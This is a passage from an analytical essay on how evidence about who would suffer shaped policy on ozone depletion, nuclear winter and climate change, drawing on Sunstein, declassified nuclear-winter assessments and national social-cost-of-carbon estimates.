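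European governments were also less convinced of the harm. They thought the science too speculative to justify the cost, and some officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Most of the European public took little interest, while American consumers had already cut back on spray cans. British and American officials could read the same research, so its existence cannot explain why only one of the two governments acted on it. Officials also had to believe that the research described a danger to their own country, and to give that danger more weight than a large exporter's losses.

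The American government first proposed cuts of 95 percent, and the Europeans offered a freeze. The treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise, although scientific work also suggested that it would keep ozone loss small. Grundmann attributes the European shift largely to politics. In his account, the Community stopped resisting after Green politicians entered the West German parliament, and its partners outmanoeuvred Britain, which held out until after Montreal. By 1990 the Community was pressing for a complete end to CFCs by 2000. By then Imperial Chemical Industries, which had encouraged the British government to resist, had seen that it could make money from the replacements.

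### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had changed its position in a similar way earlier. One of its senior executives had once told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative", but in 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze. According to Auffhammer and colleagues, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs also dropped its opposition to international controls that year.

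Sunstein thinks it remains unclear why DuPont supported a freeze on CFCs. The company presented the freeze as a precaution after the discovery of the ozone hole, but it was also making progress on substitutes, and CFCs were not especially profitable. A treaty would also create a worldwide market for substitutes, where American companies expected an advantage over foreign ones. DuPont warned that participation had to be broad, or production would move to countries outside the treaty. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

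In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett treats this commercial interest as an important reason for Montreal's success. He agrees that ozone loss harmed every country, that the damage was large and that CFCs were fairly cheap to replace. But he adds that the companies making CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. Lee Thomas, who ran EPA at the time, later told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that business was also supportive and that alternatives had a market.

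Cheaper substitutes are therefore a serious rival to the claim that evidence about harm changed American policy. They were probably not needed to make the treaty worthwhile for the country as a whole, because Moore's ratio of 100 to 1 was already based on a high estimate of the cost, but they mattered to the companies, which might otherwise have fought the treaty. Part of the fall in *c* in the 1980s was also a delayed effect of what Americans had learned about *λL* from research in the 1970s. That research led to the ban on spray cans, which gave American companies a reason to look for alternatives and left them with less to lose from a treaty.

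DuPont's next decision followed new evidence much more closely. In March 1988 its chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. That same month, a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Three weeks after refusing, DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The panel had found losses above the countries that made most of the CFCs, not only above Antarctica, so its report was evidence about who would be harmed as well as how much. The report came six months after governments signed the treaty, so it cannot explain why they signed, but it may help explain why they soon tightened the limits.

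### Paying China and India to join

China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. They used a small fraction of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals in the late 1980s, but they had about 35 percent of its people and a fast-growing demand for refrigerators. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four. Pfluger cites projections that China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could together add as much CFC production as the whole world had in 1986, even if all four kept to the treaty's original rules for developing countries.

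Lower cancer risk among people with darker skin may explain some of this reluctance, but Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environmental agency as saying that "we'll suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down, because a fifth of the world's people were Chinese. The spokesman added that China would keep producing the chemicals anyway because the call for modernization was "so irresistible". One remark does not establish what a government believed, but it shows that an official could accept that his country would be badly harmed (a large *λ*) and still rank economic growth higher.

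Joining the Montreal Protocol became less expensive for developing countries in 1990, when industrial countries agreed in London to pay the extra costs of complying. The fund they created started with 400 million dollars and had received more than 2.5 billion by 2009. Industrial countries also promised to transfer the technology for making substitutes. Developing countries already had an extra ten years to meet the limits, and any that stayed outside the treaty faced its ban on trade in the chemicals it controlled and in products containing them.

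China accepted fairly readily. Its refrigerator makers wanted to keep selling abroad, and the fund gave smaller industries that sold only at home, such as foam makers, a reason to switch. Its environmental agency also expected to gain staff and influence by running the projects. India was much more reluctant. About two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used the chemicals were small or informal, and the government did not know how to find them all. Officials feared India would come to depend on chemicals it could not make, and critics called the treaty "green imperialism". Indian environmental scientists preferred to spend their limited resources on local pollution. Pfluger concludes that India joined because this was the best way to get the payments and avoid the trade restrictions.

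Barrett explains that the two incentives worked well together because the payments ensured that developing countries lost nothing by joining, while the trade ban would hurt those that stayed out. Penalties usually hurt those who impose them, but he says governments believed this threat because members worried that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty, and so had their own reasons to restrict trade with them. Members never had to impose the ban.

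Even a state whose share of the harm is zero will join if a payment covers *c* and there is a penalty for staying out. The decisions of China and India are therefore almost no evidence of whether they had learned that ozone loss would hurt them. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the treaty, argues that developing countries did not make full use of their strong bargaining position, so China and India might even have got more by holding out.

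### The objection that this history is too convenient

Grundmann argues that a coalition of scientists and officials in the EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere won a strong treaty despite Reagan's long resistance. Accidents helped them, including the rise of the German Greens and American manufacturers' wish to see their European competitors regulated too. Grundmann rejects the idea that cost-benefit analysis produced the American position. In 2012 Sunstein held up Reagan's ozone policy as an example for President Obama to follow on climate change, which Grundmann calls a rewriting of history.

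The legal scholar Jonathan Adler, another critic of Sunstein, was writing mainly about climate policy, but his argument also applies to ozone. In *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that a country's total gains and losses are a poor guide to what its government does, because groups with concentrated gains or losses often get their way even when everyone else loses. That fits Britain well, where one company's interests outweighed a large expected benefit to the public. It also fits the importance of DuPont's change of position.

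In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn't Be Cool”*, Magraw draws on his years as an American official to describe policy as the result of a struggle between agencies with different duties and values. These agencies also treat cost-benefit analysis differently. The Clean Air Act, for example, prohibited EPA from basing decisions on it. But Magraw joined the government in 1992, so he offers no direct evidence about the ozone decision.

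The best evidence against Grundmann's view comes from the participants. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, whose history Grundmann relies on, called the Council's study "a major break" in the cabinet dispute. The declassified papers support Benedick, showing that economists who disliked regulation changed sides after looking at the numbers and then argued for the treaty in front of the president.

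The Council's study may not have been decisive. The National Security Archive describes Reagan's move from indecision on 18 June to approval on 24 June as "something of a mystery". Benedick gave much of the credit to the Secretary of State, George Shultz. Surgeons had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987, and some scholars speculate that this influenced him. Above all, the State Department and EPA were already pressing for deep cuts before the Council did its calculation, so the study helped them defend a position they had reached without it.

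Grundmann is therefore right about the formal analysis, but this weakens Sunstein's broader explanation less, because that explanation does not require every official to have read the analysis. Americans had come to expect ozone loss to give them cancer, and they expected giving up CFCs to cost them little. Consumers, Congress and EPA had acted on those expectations in the 1970s, long before the Council put a price on the harm.

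### How much of the outcome each explanation covers

EPA's projections help show how far the United States could have protected itself by acting alone. The agency expected the ozone layer to lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 without any controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States made cuts, and 1.9 percent with the treaty. American cuts alone would thus have prevented about 38 percent of the loss that the treaty was expected to prevent. By 2100, the expected loss was 50 percent without controls, 49 percent with American cuts alone, and 1.2 percent with the treaty, which reduces the American share to about 2 percent. Acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing.

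The harm that Americans expected to suffer is the main reason their government, which led the negotiations, was willing to cut emissions and worked so hard to persuade other countries to join. The threat of court-ordered controls and the interests of American companies pushed in the same direction. This case does not show whether evidence about the size of the harm or about its distribution mattered more, because the Council's estimate of American deaths depended on both. Most of the new findings before 1987 concerned size.

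The same explanation is much weaker for Europe, which faced a similar danger but resisted for a decade. Industrial countries consumed about 88 percent of CFCs in 1987, so the treaty could have achieved little at the start without the Europeans. Party politics and competition between chemical companies explain more of their change of position, though the 1988 evidence of northern ozone losses may have helped. Payments and the threat of trade restrictions explain nearly all of the change in China and India. Their emissions had little effect on the ozone layer in 1987, but much of the protection expected by 2100 depended on developing countries like them.

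Substitutes made all of these decisions easier. They reduced industry's resistance in the United States and then in Britain, and allowed governments to replace a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. They also reduced the money needed for the fund that brought China and India into the treaty, because the fund paid only the extra cost of doing without CFCs.

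## Nuclear winter: a harm that would return to the attacker

A country that gave up CFCs still needed other countries to do the same, whereas an attacker can avoid the nuclear winter damage from its own attack by not launching it. The harm would also reach every state, and none could easily pay to escape it. Evidence about who would suffer should therefore have had more influence on nuclear policy than it had on ozone policy. Scientists published the nuclear winter finding in 1983, when the two superpowers had about 40,000 nuclear warheads between them, and governments studied it for several years. But there is little sign that any nuclear-armed state changed its war plans because of it.

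### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion starts fires, and the blast starts more by breaking gas lines and fuel tanks. In a dense city, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises through a central column and wind rushes in from every side. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) explains that a firestorm consumes all the fuel inside it and carries more smoke into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years. Its dark soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which makes the smoke rise further. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the surface cools, rainfall patterns shift, and crops fail.

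Gilbert White, a former chairman of the research institute Resources for the Future, told a 1985 symposium that a single freezing day could wipe out Japan's entire rice crop. John Ahearne, a policy researcher who also spoke there, repeated the point in the magazine Resources.

Researchers had long studied the dust and radioactive fallout from nuclear war, but they overlooked smoke until Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to it in 1982. The next year the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the first estimates of the cooling, in a paper known as TTAPS, after their initials. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), then secret, summarizes their results. Their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war with 10,400 warheads. It put 225 million tons of smoke into the air, blocked more than 95 percent of sunlight over the northern mid-latitudes for more than a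 week, and kept land temperatures below freezing for about three months.

The cooling depended more on what burned than on the total explosive power. In another TTAPS scenario, 1,000 smaller warheads hit about 100 cities and caused severe cooling with a fiftieth of the explosive power. A 3,000-megaton attack that avoided cities had milder effects. The comparison is imperfect because the group used different assumptions about smoke for the attack on cities.

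The TTAPS model also left out the oceans, which store heat and warm the land near them. Modellers who included the oceans found that temperatures would fall by around 10°C, compared with up to 30°C in TTAPS, and some began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". A fall of that size could still be disastrous. The CIA's analysts pointed out that crops failed across Europe and the United States the year after the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which lowered the average global temperature by only about 1°C.

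### Self-deterrence

In the winter of 1983–84, Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a nuclear attack could ruin the attacker even if the enemy did not retaliate. Nuclear strategists had assumed that retaliation was an attacker's main worry. As the Arms Control Association describes Sagan's reasoning, the United States might win a nuclear war with little damage from Soviet weapons and still not survive the smoke from the cities it had burned. A government that understood this would hold back to protect itself. This self-deterrence could apply to any danger that also harms whoever causes it, including loss of control over an AI system.

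Sagan also proposed a rough threshold for nuclear winter of between 500 and 2,000 warheads, depending on their power and targets. This implied a goal for disarmament, because states with arsenals below the threshold could not cause a nuclear winter even if they used every weapon. The CIA's analysts thought the word "threshold" was misleading because they expected the cooling to worsen gradually with more smoke. The same number of warheads could also produce very different amounts of smoke, depending on the weather and the cities they hit.

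Sagan's argument changes a government's decision only under certain conditions. Suppose that an attacker expects to gain *g* from a first strike, that retaliation would cost it *R*, and that it puts the chance of retaliation at *r*. Without nuclear winter, attacking looks better than not attacking if *g* is greater than *rR*. Nuclear winter adds the attacker's own harm, *λL*, so the condition becomes

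*g* > *rR* + *λL*

The table gives the expected result of a first strike for an attacker that would gain 10 from the strike, lose 100 from retaliation and lose 30 from nuclear winter. Not attacking is worth 0.

| Chance of retaliation | Without nuclear winter | With nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −80 | −110 |
| 5% | 5 | −25 |

Nuclear winter makes the strike worse in both rows but changes the decision only in the second. With these numbers, it changes the decision only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 10 percent. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before it can use them. The CIA's analysts similarly wrote that even a strike that destroyed an adversary's entire ability to retaliate could bring about the attacker's own destruction.

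The analysts thought the Soviet Union might suffer somewhat more than the United States, because prevailing winds would bring smoke from America and Europe to Soviet territory faster than they would carry Soviet smoke to America. Soviet farming was also less diverse and more concentrated in a few regions. Nuclear winter could thus have harmed every country and still given Moscow more reason than Washington for restraint.

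### The boomerang effect

In January 1985 J.J. Gertler, an analyst at the research organization RAND, examined what nuclear winter meant for American strategy. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) describes his analysis in detail. Gertler called the harm a strike would do to the country that launched it the "boomerang effect", and he wanted American leaders to know its likely size for every detonation before they gave any orders. He argued that a large enough first strike could hurt the attacker at least as much as the victim.

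He thought nuclear winter could strain NATO. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise would be harder to believe if a nuclear war in Europe would severely harm Americans even if no weapon hit the United States. The Soviet Union, which had stronger conventional forces, might then risk an invasion. Small "battlefield" weapons would no longer be a separate category, since any nuclear weapon might help start a nuclear winter. And because either the British or the French arsenal could cause one by itself, Europeans and Americans might conclude that Europe no longer needed American protection.

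Gertler identified a way in which evidence of universal harm could make war more likely. The chance of retaliation in the table depends partly on whether the victim would choose to retaliate, and a victim that feared nuclear winter might not. An attacker that doesn't believe in nuclear winter but thinks its enemy does might therefore lower its estimate of the chance of retaliation from 90 percent to 5 percent. Its expected result would then rise from −80 to 5, and attacking would look worthwhile. Self-deterrence is safe only if both sides believe the evidence, so Gertler warned against changing American policy alone and wanted to encourage the Soviet Union to take nuclear winter seriously.

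The danger is probably smaller after an all-out attack. According to the National Academies, the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. A country hit by a massive strike would face darkness and cold whatever it did, so its own reply might add little to them. Gertler's concern applies better to a small attack or a war confined to Europe, where a nuclear reply could itself cause the cooling.

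Gertler recommended that the United States avoid targeting cities and forests and move towards accurate weapons with small yields or no nuclear warhead. These measures would reduce the boomerang effect without requiring the country to give up nuclear deterrence.

### How Washington, NATO and Moscow responded

The American government had heard much the same warning from its own scientists. In a 1983 internal study, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, concluded that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive account republished by Portside (2024). In February 1985 Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and said that "a great many reputable scientists" expected such a war to end in "no victory for anyone" (clip in Retro Report's film about the debate).

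The next month Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave Congress a review it had ordered, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that scientists had the mechanism roughly right but stressed that nobody could predict the size of the effect. As an example, he cited researchers who had calculated the smoke from wildfires target by target and found between 30 and almost 300 times less than TTAPS had assumed. The discrepancy was serious but concerned fires outside cities, and the main worry was smoke from burning cities.

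Weinberger concluded that the possibility of nuclear winter "only strengthen[ed] the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. He thought the United States was already pursuing this aim in the right way, through deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. He rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter alone would deter Soviet leaders, because Americans could not be sure those leaders expected it. The White House science adviser, George Keyworth, called the review "mostly mush", and Congress asked for a fuller one. The Pentagon's second review, in 1986, reached the same conclusion. It relied heavily on the physicist Edward Teller, who considered the TTAPS findings speculative and wanted a larger defence budget.

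Pentagon officials also briefed NATO in March 1985, but the alliance made no public comment until the following year. According to Malhotra and Jaworek, NATO supported conferences that gave a platform to research minimizing the environmental effects of nuclear war, and stopped funding research on the subject. They conclude from declassified documents that some Pentagon and NATO officials played down the finding in public because they recognized how much it could affect nuclear policy. If so, these officials understood the evidence about who would suffer and saw it as a threat to a strategy they wanted to keep.

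In December 1984 the CIA and two other American agencies saw "little chance" that research on nuclear winter would directly lead to major cuts in Soviet nuclear forces. They thought the evidence was not yet convincing and, more importantly, that Soviet leaders could see no sign of the United States changing its own weapons programmes. The second reason suggests an assurance game, with Moscow waiting for Washington to act.

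The same analysts thought that accepting nuclear winter would contradict Soviet plans for massive early strikes, so Soviet leaders would demand "exceptionally high standards" of proof, which scientists probably could not meet. Any evidence about harm would have less influence on a government that would have to give up a favoured strategy if it believed the evidence, because that government has a motive to doubt it.

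Soviet officials publicly treated nuclear winter as a certainty and used it to campaign against American weapons. Soviet scientists predicted worse cooling than TTAPS did, partly because they assumed far more smoke, but they admitted in private that large uncertainties remained. Weinberger dismissed their work as propaganda. The campaign may have made the finding less persuasive in Washington, though the original research was American.

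The best evidence that nuclear winter research influenced a leader concerns Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, three months after the CIA's assessment. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter made him more concerned about nuclear war and the arms race. According to the Arms Control Association, he took the prospect far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. In 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. But Gorbachev gave this testimony afterwards, and it does not establish that he would have refused the treaty without the research. He may already have wanted to end the arms race and welcomed nuclear winter as one more argument.

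### Why the added harm changed so little

Most governments already considered nuclear war unacceptable. Ahearne thought that nearly everyone in the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe who had thought about it expected nuclear war to destroy the countries that fought it. For them, nuclear winter added to what was already a catastrophe, as in the first row of the table. He expected it to matter more to people who thought a nuclear war was winnable, but he doubted that there were any. There probably were some, because early Reagan administration policy, according to Malhotra and Jaworek, held that a nuclear war was winnable or at least survivable.

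The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a study for the Pentagon in which Palomar, a consulting firm, made a related point. Palomar reasoned that if only a very large war could cause nuclear winter, the immediate destruction would be so great that planners could almost ignore the cold that followed. But if a small war could cause it, the United States could no longer credibly threaten limited strikes, because they might endanger its own survival. The influence of the finding therefore depended on how little smoke could cause a nuclear winter, which was among the least certain parts of the science.

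Even a proven danger might not have changed American policy. In the preface to his review, Weinberger recalled earlier alarms about the worldwide effects of nuclear weapons. Each time, he wrote, officials had concluded that the basis of American policy would remain sound even if the effect were very widespread and very severe. He reasoned that a more terrible war is more important to prevent, and that preventing it requires a strong nuclear deterrent. By that logic, an increase in *L* is always a reason to keep the same policy. Scientific doubt therefore only partly explains Washington's response, though it made the response easier to defend.

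Officials also hoped to reduce the harm without giving up the weapons. Weinberger said that more accurate weapons had already let the United States cut the total explosive power of its arsenal to almost a quarter of its earlier level over about 20 years, and that American strategy did not target civilian populations. That policy was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the same strategy required threatening the Soviet Union's political and economic assets, many of which were in cities. The changes also began before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. In 1985 Palomar found that American planners still did not consider smoke when choosing targets.

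Weinberger claimed that even a simple missile shield might do more to limit the climate effects than any arms reductions Moscow was likely to accept. A shield could prevent many fires by stopping Soviet warheads. But it would not stop the smoke from Soviet cities that American warheads had set alight, which was the harm Sagan had said would return to the attacker.

Some of the predicted responses would have reduced the smoke from a nuclear war without making war less likely. Palomar warned that nuclear winter could make it more attractive to attack the enemy's command centres, since this would take far fewer warheads than attacking its missiles. The CIA's analysts suggested that Soviet leaders might put more emphasis on conventional and biological weapons. Immediate dangers could also outweigh later ones. The Nautilus Institute's *Implications of the “Nuclear Winter” Thesis* quotes a declassified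 study which predicted that the United States would give priority to limiting immediate damage to its own territory, even if a nuclear winter might eventually cover the planet.

The politics of the research gave sceptics another reason to dismiss it. Sagan's group announced its findings at a well-publicized conference in October 1983, before *Science* had finished reviewing the paper, and its members openly hoped to influence disarmament talks. When later models showed less extreme cooling, von Hippel recalls, much of the public concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Scouras and colleagues think governments lost interest partly because there were no practical policies for dealing with the problem, but mainly because the end of the Cold War made a war between the superpowers seem much less likely.

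### What scientists still dispute

Since 2007, researchers have revisited the subject with better climate models and studied smaller wars, especially between India and Pakistan. Malhotra and Jaworek cite a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food* of more than two billion victims after a regional war and up to five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Most of them would live in countries that no weapon had hit. Cooling would damage harvests in North America and Russia, which supply much of the world's grain, and countries in Africa and the Middle East that import their food would then struggle to buy it. In a 2013 study, Xia and Alan Robock estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would significantly reduce China's rice production for a decade.

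In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged these results. They modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found negligible effects on the climate. They disagreed with earlier researchers about how much material would burn and what the soot would be made of. Nearly everyone accepts that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the earth, so the dispute is mainly about how much would reach it.

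The Arms Control Association points out that opinion divides largely by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe effects, while most critics have worked for laboratories that design nuclear weapons and benefit from spending on them. The critics' employment is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but it does not show that their conclusions are wrong. Some of the civilian scientists also had political aims.

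The National Academies left the question open in their 2025 review. They ran no models of their own, and warned that the uncertainties at each step compound one another. Past city fires, for example, may be a poor guide because building materials and fire safety standards have changed. The National Academies also noted that the wars that now seem plausible are far smaller than those modelled in the 1980s. The largest scenario in their review involves 2,000 warheads, about a fifth of the number in the main TTAPS scenario. But civilian researchers calculated in 2007 that a war with the reduced American and Russian arsenals could still cool the earth as much as the last ice age.

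Brian Toon, one of the original TTAPS scientists, lectured on nuclear winter at Stanford University in October 2026. In his abstract, in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he wrote that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. He added that deaths from environmental change are much harder to predict than deaths from blast and burns.

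A distant war could also harm a country through trade, whether or not the climate cooled. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices and cause economic shocks far from the explosions. An attacker that relies on imports would have reason to fear these effects even if the Los Alamos scientists are right about the smoke.

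### The states outside the war

The prospect of nuclear winter made the greatest difference to countries that had expected to stay out of a nuclear war. Ahearne compared them to spectators at a boxing match, who could watch the bloodshed at no risk. He considered the finding especially significant for India, China, Japan, Brazil and Australia. One study suggested that India would be freezing fifteen days after a war in July, and another that Southeast Asia might lose its monsoon rains. The harm these countries could expect had risen from close to zero to a level that could threaten their survival. Gertler warned that countries newly "placed at direct risk" might side with whichever superpower seemed to take the danger more seriously.

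Most of these countries could do little with the knowledge, because they had no nuclear weapons to give up and could protect themselves only by persuading the states that had them. A small island that suffers from other countries' pollution is in the same position. From 2013 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and most of the world's governments attended. They discussed harm that crosses borders and lasts for generations, and concluded that no state or international body could provide adequate help after a nuclear explosion. Nuclear-armed states mostly stayed away, although the United States went to the third conference, in Vienna in 2014.

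The conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017 and which came into force in 2021. The Arms Control Association describes the prospect of severe climate disruption as an important part of the reasoning of the treaty's supporters. This is the clearest case in which evidence that nuclear war would harm bystanders contributed to an international agreement. But it is weak evidence that such knowledge leads states to make sacrifices, because no nuclear-armed state has joined, and a country without nuclear weapons gives up little by promising not to have them.

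Some countries on Ahearne's list did not reject nuclear weapons after learning that they were at risk. India later built its own arsenal. Japan still relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence and has not joined the treaty. Both governments gave more weight to the danger of attack by a particular enemy than to the risk of famine after a war between other countries.

In 2023 the treaty's scientific advisers proposed a new United Nations study of the effects of nuclear war (Global Issues, *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Ireland and New Zealand, with a coalition of 48 countries, introduced a resolution to create the study, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. According to the campaign group UNA-UK, 144 countries voted in favour, including eight NATO members. China was the only nuclear-armed state to support it,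 while Britain, France and Russia voted against it and the United States abstained.

The resolution, which three nuclear states voted against, created a panel of 21 scientists, who will report in 2027. The United Nations last carried out a study of this kind in 1988. After the panel first met in September 2025, its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told The Japan Times and other reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states "through the power of science".

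## Climate change: expected gains, adaptation and unequal losses

A nuclear winter would hurt every state, but economists in the 1990s did not expect climate change to do so. The American economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose estimates were among the most influential, put the present value of the worldwide damage at about 4 trillion dollars and expected it to fall very unevenly. They estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its income and Western Europe 2.8 percent, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, while Russia would gain 0.65 percent.

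The governments of three of the largest emitters could therefore accept that climate change was a serious problem for the world and still doubt that it was one for their own countries. Evidence about the size of the harm and evidence about who would suffer had both given the United States a reason to protect the ozone layer. With climate change, the size of the harm was a reason for these governments to act, but the evidence about who would suffer weakened that reason.

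### The American calculation on Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries as a group to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Sunstein uses Nordhaus and Boyer's figures, in billions of 1990 dollars, to describe what American officials could expect from it:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under the treaty | 12 | 325 | −313 |
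| United States, acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| World, under the treaty | 96 | 338 | −242 |

On these figures, the United States would have paid 325 billion dollars for Kyoto and received 12 billion of the 96 billion in benefits, or an eighth. The treaty would have been a bad bargain for Americans even if they had received all 96 billion, so the main problem was how little harm it would prevent, rather than how much of the benefit would go to other countries. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it set no limits for developing countries and required only small cuts from industrial ones. With an eighth of the benefit, the United States would have broken even only if the treaty had prevented about 2.6 trillion dollars of damage, almost two-thirds of all the damage they expected from climate change.

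The cost was also very uncertain, because it depended heavily on whether American companies could buy unused emission permits abroad instead of cutting their own emissions. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate ranged from 91 billion dollars with worldwide trading to 852 billion with none, and even the lowest figure was more than seven times the benefit. Other estimates also varied widely. An early Clinton administration analysis put the increase in the average family's energy bill at 70 to 110 dollars a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at 2,700 dollars per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated but notes that it was widely publicized.

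The treaty set no limits for China or India, and both refused American requests to accept limits later. China's refusal fits Nordhaus and Boyer's low estimate of its losses. India's does not, because India had more to lose than any other country mentioned above. According to Magraw, developing countries thought that industrial countries had caused the problem and grown rich in doing so, and they would not accept binding cuts until industrial countries had shown that they would make cuts themselves. This reason has little to do with how much climate change would harm China or India.

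### How economists calculate one country's harm

Nordhaus and Boyer divided the world into a few regions, but since 2018 economists have made estimates for nearly every country. These estimates start from the social cost of carbon, which is the future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. A country's own cost of carbon is the part of that damage it suffers itself, or *λL* for a single tonne.

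To calculate how an extra tonne of emissions would affect each country's income, researchers first project the country's population and economy without climate change. They then use climate models to estimate how much the extra tonne would warm the country. A damage function, which relates temperature to income, converts that warming into a loss or gain for every future year. Finally, they discount the later years, so that a dollar lost in 2090 counts for less than a dollar lost now, and add everything up.

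The climate scientist Kate Ricke and three colleagues published the first study of this kind in 2018, which Inside Climate News describes in *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other*. They took their main damage function from economists who had compared countries' economic growth in warmer and cooler years and found that output grows fastest at moderate temperatures. This implies that warming helps cold countries and hurts hot ones.

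Ricke's team put the worldwide cost at 417 dollars a tonne. India's own cost was the highest, at 86 dollars, followed by 48 for the United States and 47 for Saudi Arabia. The cost was about 24 dollars each for China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Russia, Canada and much of northern Europe gained slightly. *Deep uncertainty and broad heterogeneity in country-level social cost of carbon*, an earlier summary of the work, puts the largest gain at 11 dollars a tonne.

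The team also calculated that if every country considered only its own cost of carbon, together they would take into account only about 5 percent of the damage their emissions do. The figure is so low because each country's contribution to it is roughly its share of emissions multiplied by its share of the damage. The United States produced slightly more than 12 percent of emissions and bore about 12 percent of the damage, so it would contribute less than 2 of the 5 percentage points. India and China would each add a little over 1 point. India's share of the damage was four times its share of emissions, and the reverse was true of China.

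### Estimates that reverse the ranking

Later research has changed the answer to who gains. Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, did not use a single link between temperature and income. They estimated the effects on farming, heating, cooling, storms, disease, water supplies, sea level and several other sectors separately, for 198 countries. The table compares their main estimates with those of Ricke's team, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

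| | 2018 (Ricke's team) | 2025 (sector by sector) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 86 | Below 0 |
| United States | 48 | 1.2 |
| China | 24 | 3.9 |
| Russia | Below 0 | 1.8 |
| World | 417 | 8.4 |

Earlier estimates showed India losing from climate change and Russia gaining, but newer ones show the reverse. India gains because crops grow better with more carbon dioxide in the air, and this outweighs its losses. Russia loses mainly because its water resources dry up. Northern Europe gains in both sets of estimates.

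The worldwide totals differ by a factor of about 50, but a government may have a bigger problem when estimates for its own country disagree. If the Indian government doubts only the total, it still knows that it wants other countries to cut their emissions, but if it is unsure whether India will gain or lose, it doesn't know whether it wants those cuts.

The disagreement comes partly from the damage functions. In *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, Agarwala and Tol (2026) argue that the one Ricke's team used overstates the damage in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. Their own method can't identify countries that gain, because they estimate a loss for the whole world and assign every country a share of it according to its economy and income.

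Researchers also disagree about whether warming lowers a country's income once or slows its growth. Slower growth does more damage because the losses compound. An economy that grows by 1.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 15 percent smaller after 80 years. Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues argue in *Distribution of Climate Damages in Convergence-Consistent Growth Projections* that standard growth theory supports the smaller effect, a one-time drop in the level of income. Ricke's team had already found that such modelling choices can change which countries gain. When they allowed for the delayed effects of warm years, every country lost, and Russia, Canada and Germany went from gaining to being among the largest losers.

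The newest estimates have not settled the matter. *Country social cost of carbon estimates and their application* (Thaller, Harding and colleagues, 2026) again gives India the largest loss, at 50 dollars of a worldwide cost of 167 dollars, or 30 percent. The 2018 study put India's share at 21 percent, and the 2025 study estimated a small gain for India. Estimates based on global instead of local temperature show much larger losses overall.

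Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) studied past as well as future emissions. According to Stanford University (2026), they found that American emissions since 1990 had done more than 10 trillion dollars of damage worldwide, nearly 3 trillion of it inside the United States. The United States would then bear almost 30 percent of the harm from its own emissions, more than twice the share that Nordhaus and Boyer's Kyoto figures imply. BBC Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* reports that the United States has also lost more in total than any other country. Britain, which is in the region that Ricke's team expected to gain, has lost 880 billion dollars. These numbers are rough. For example, American emissions could have done anywhere from 180 billion to 1.3 trillion dollars of damage in India.

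### Russia

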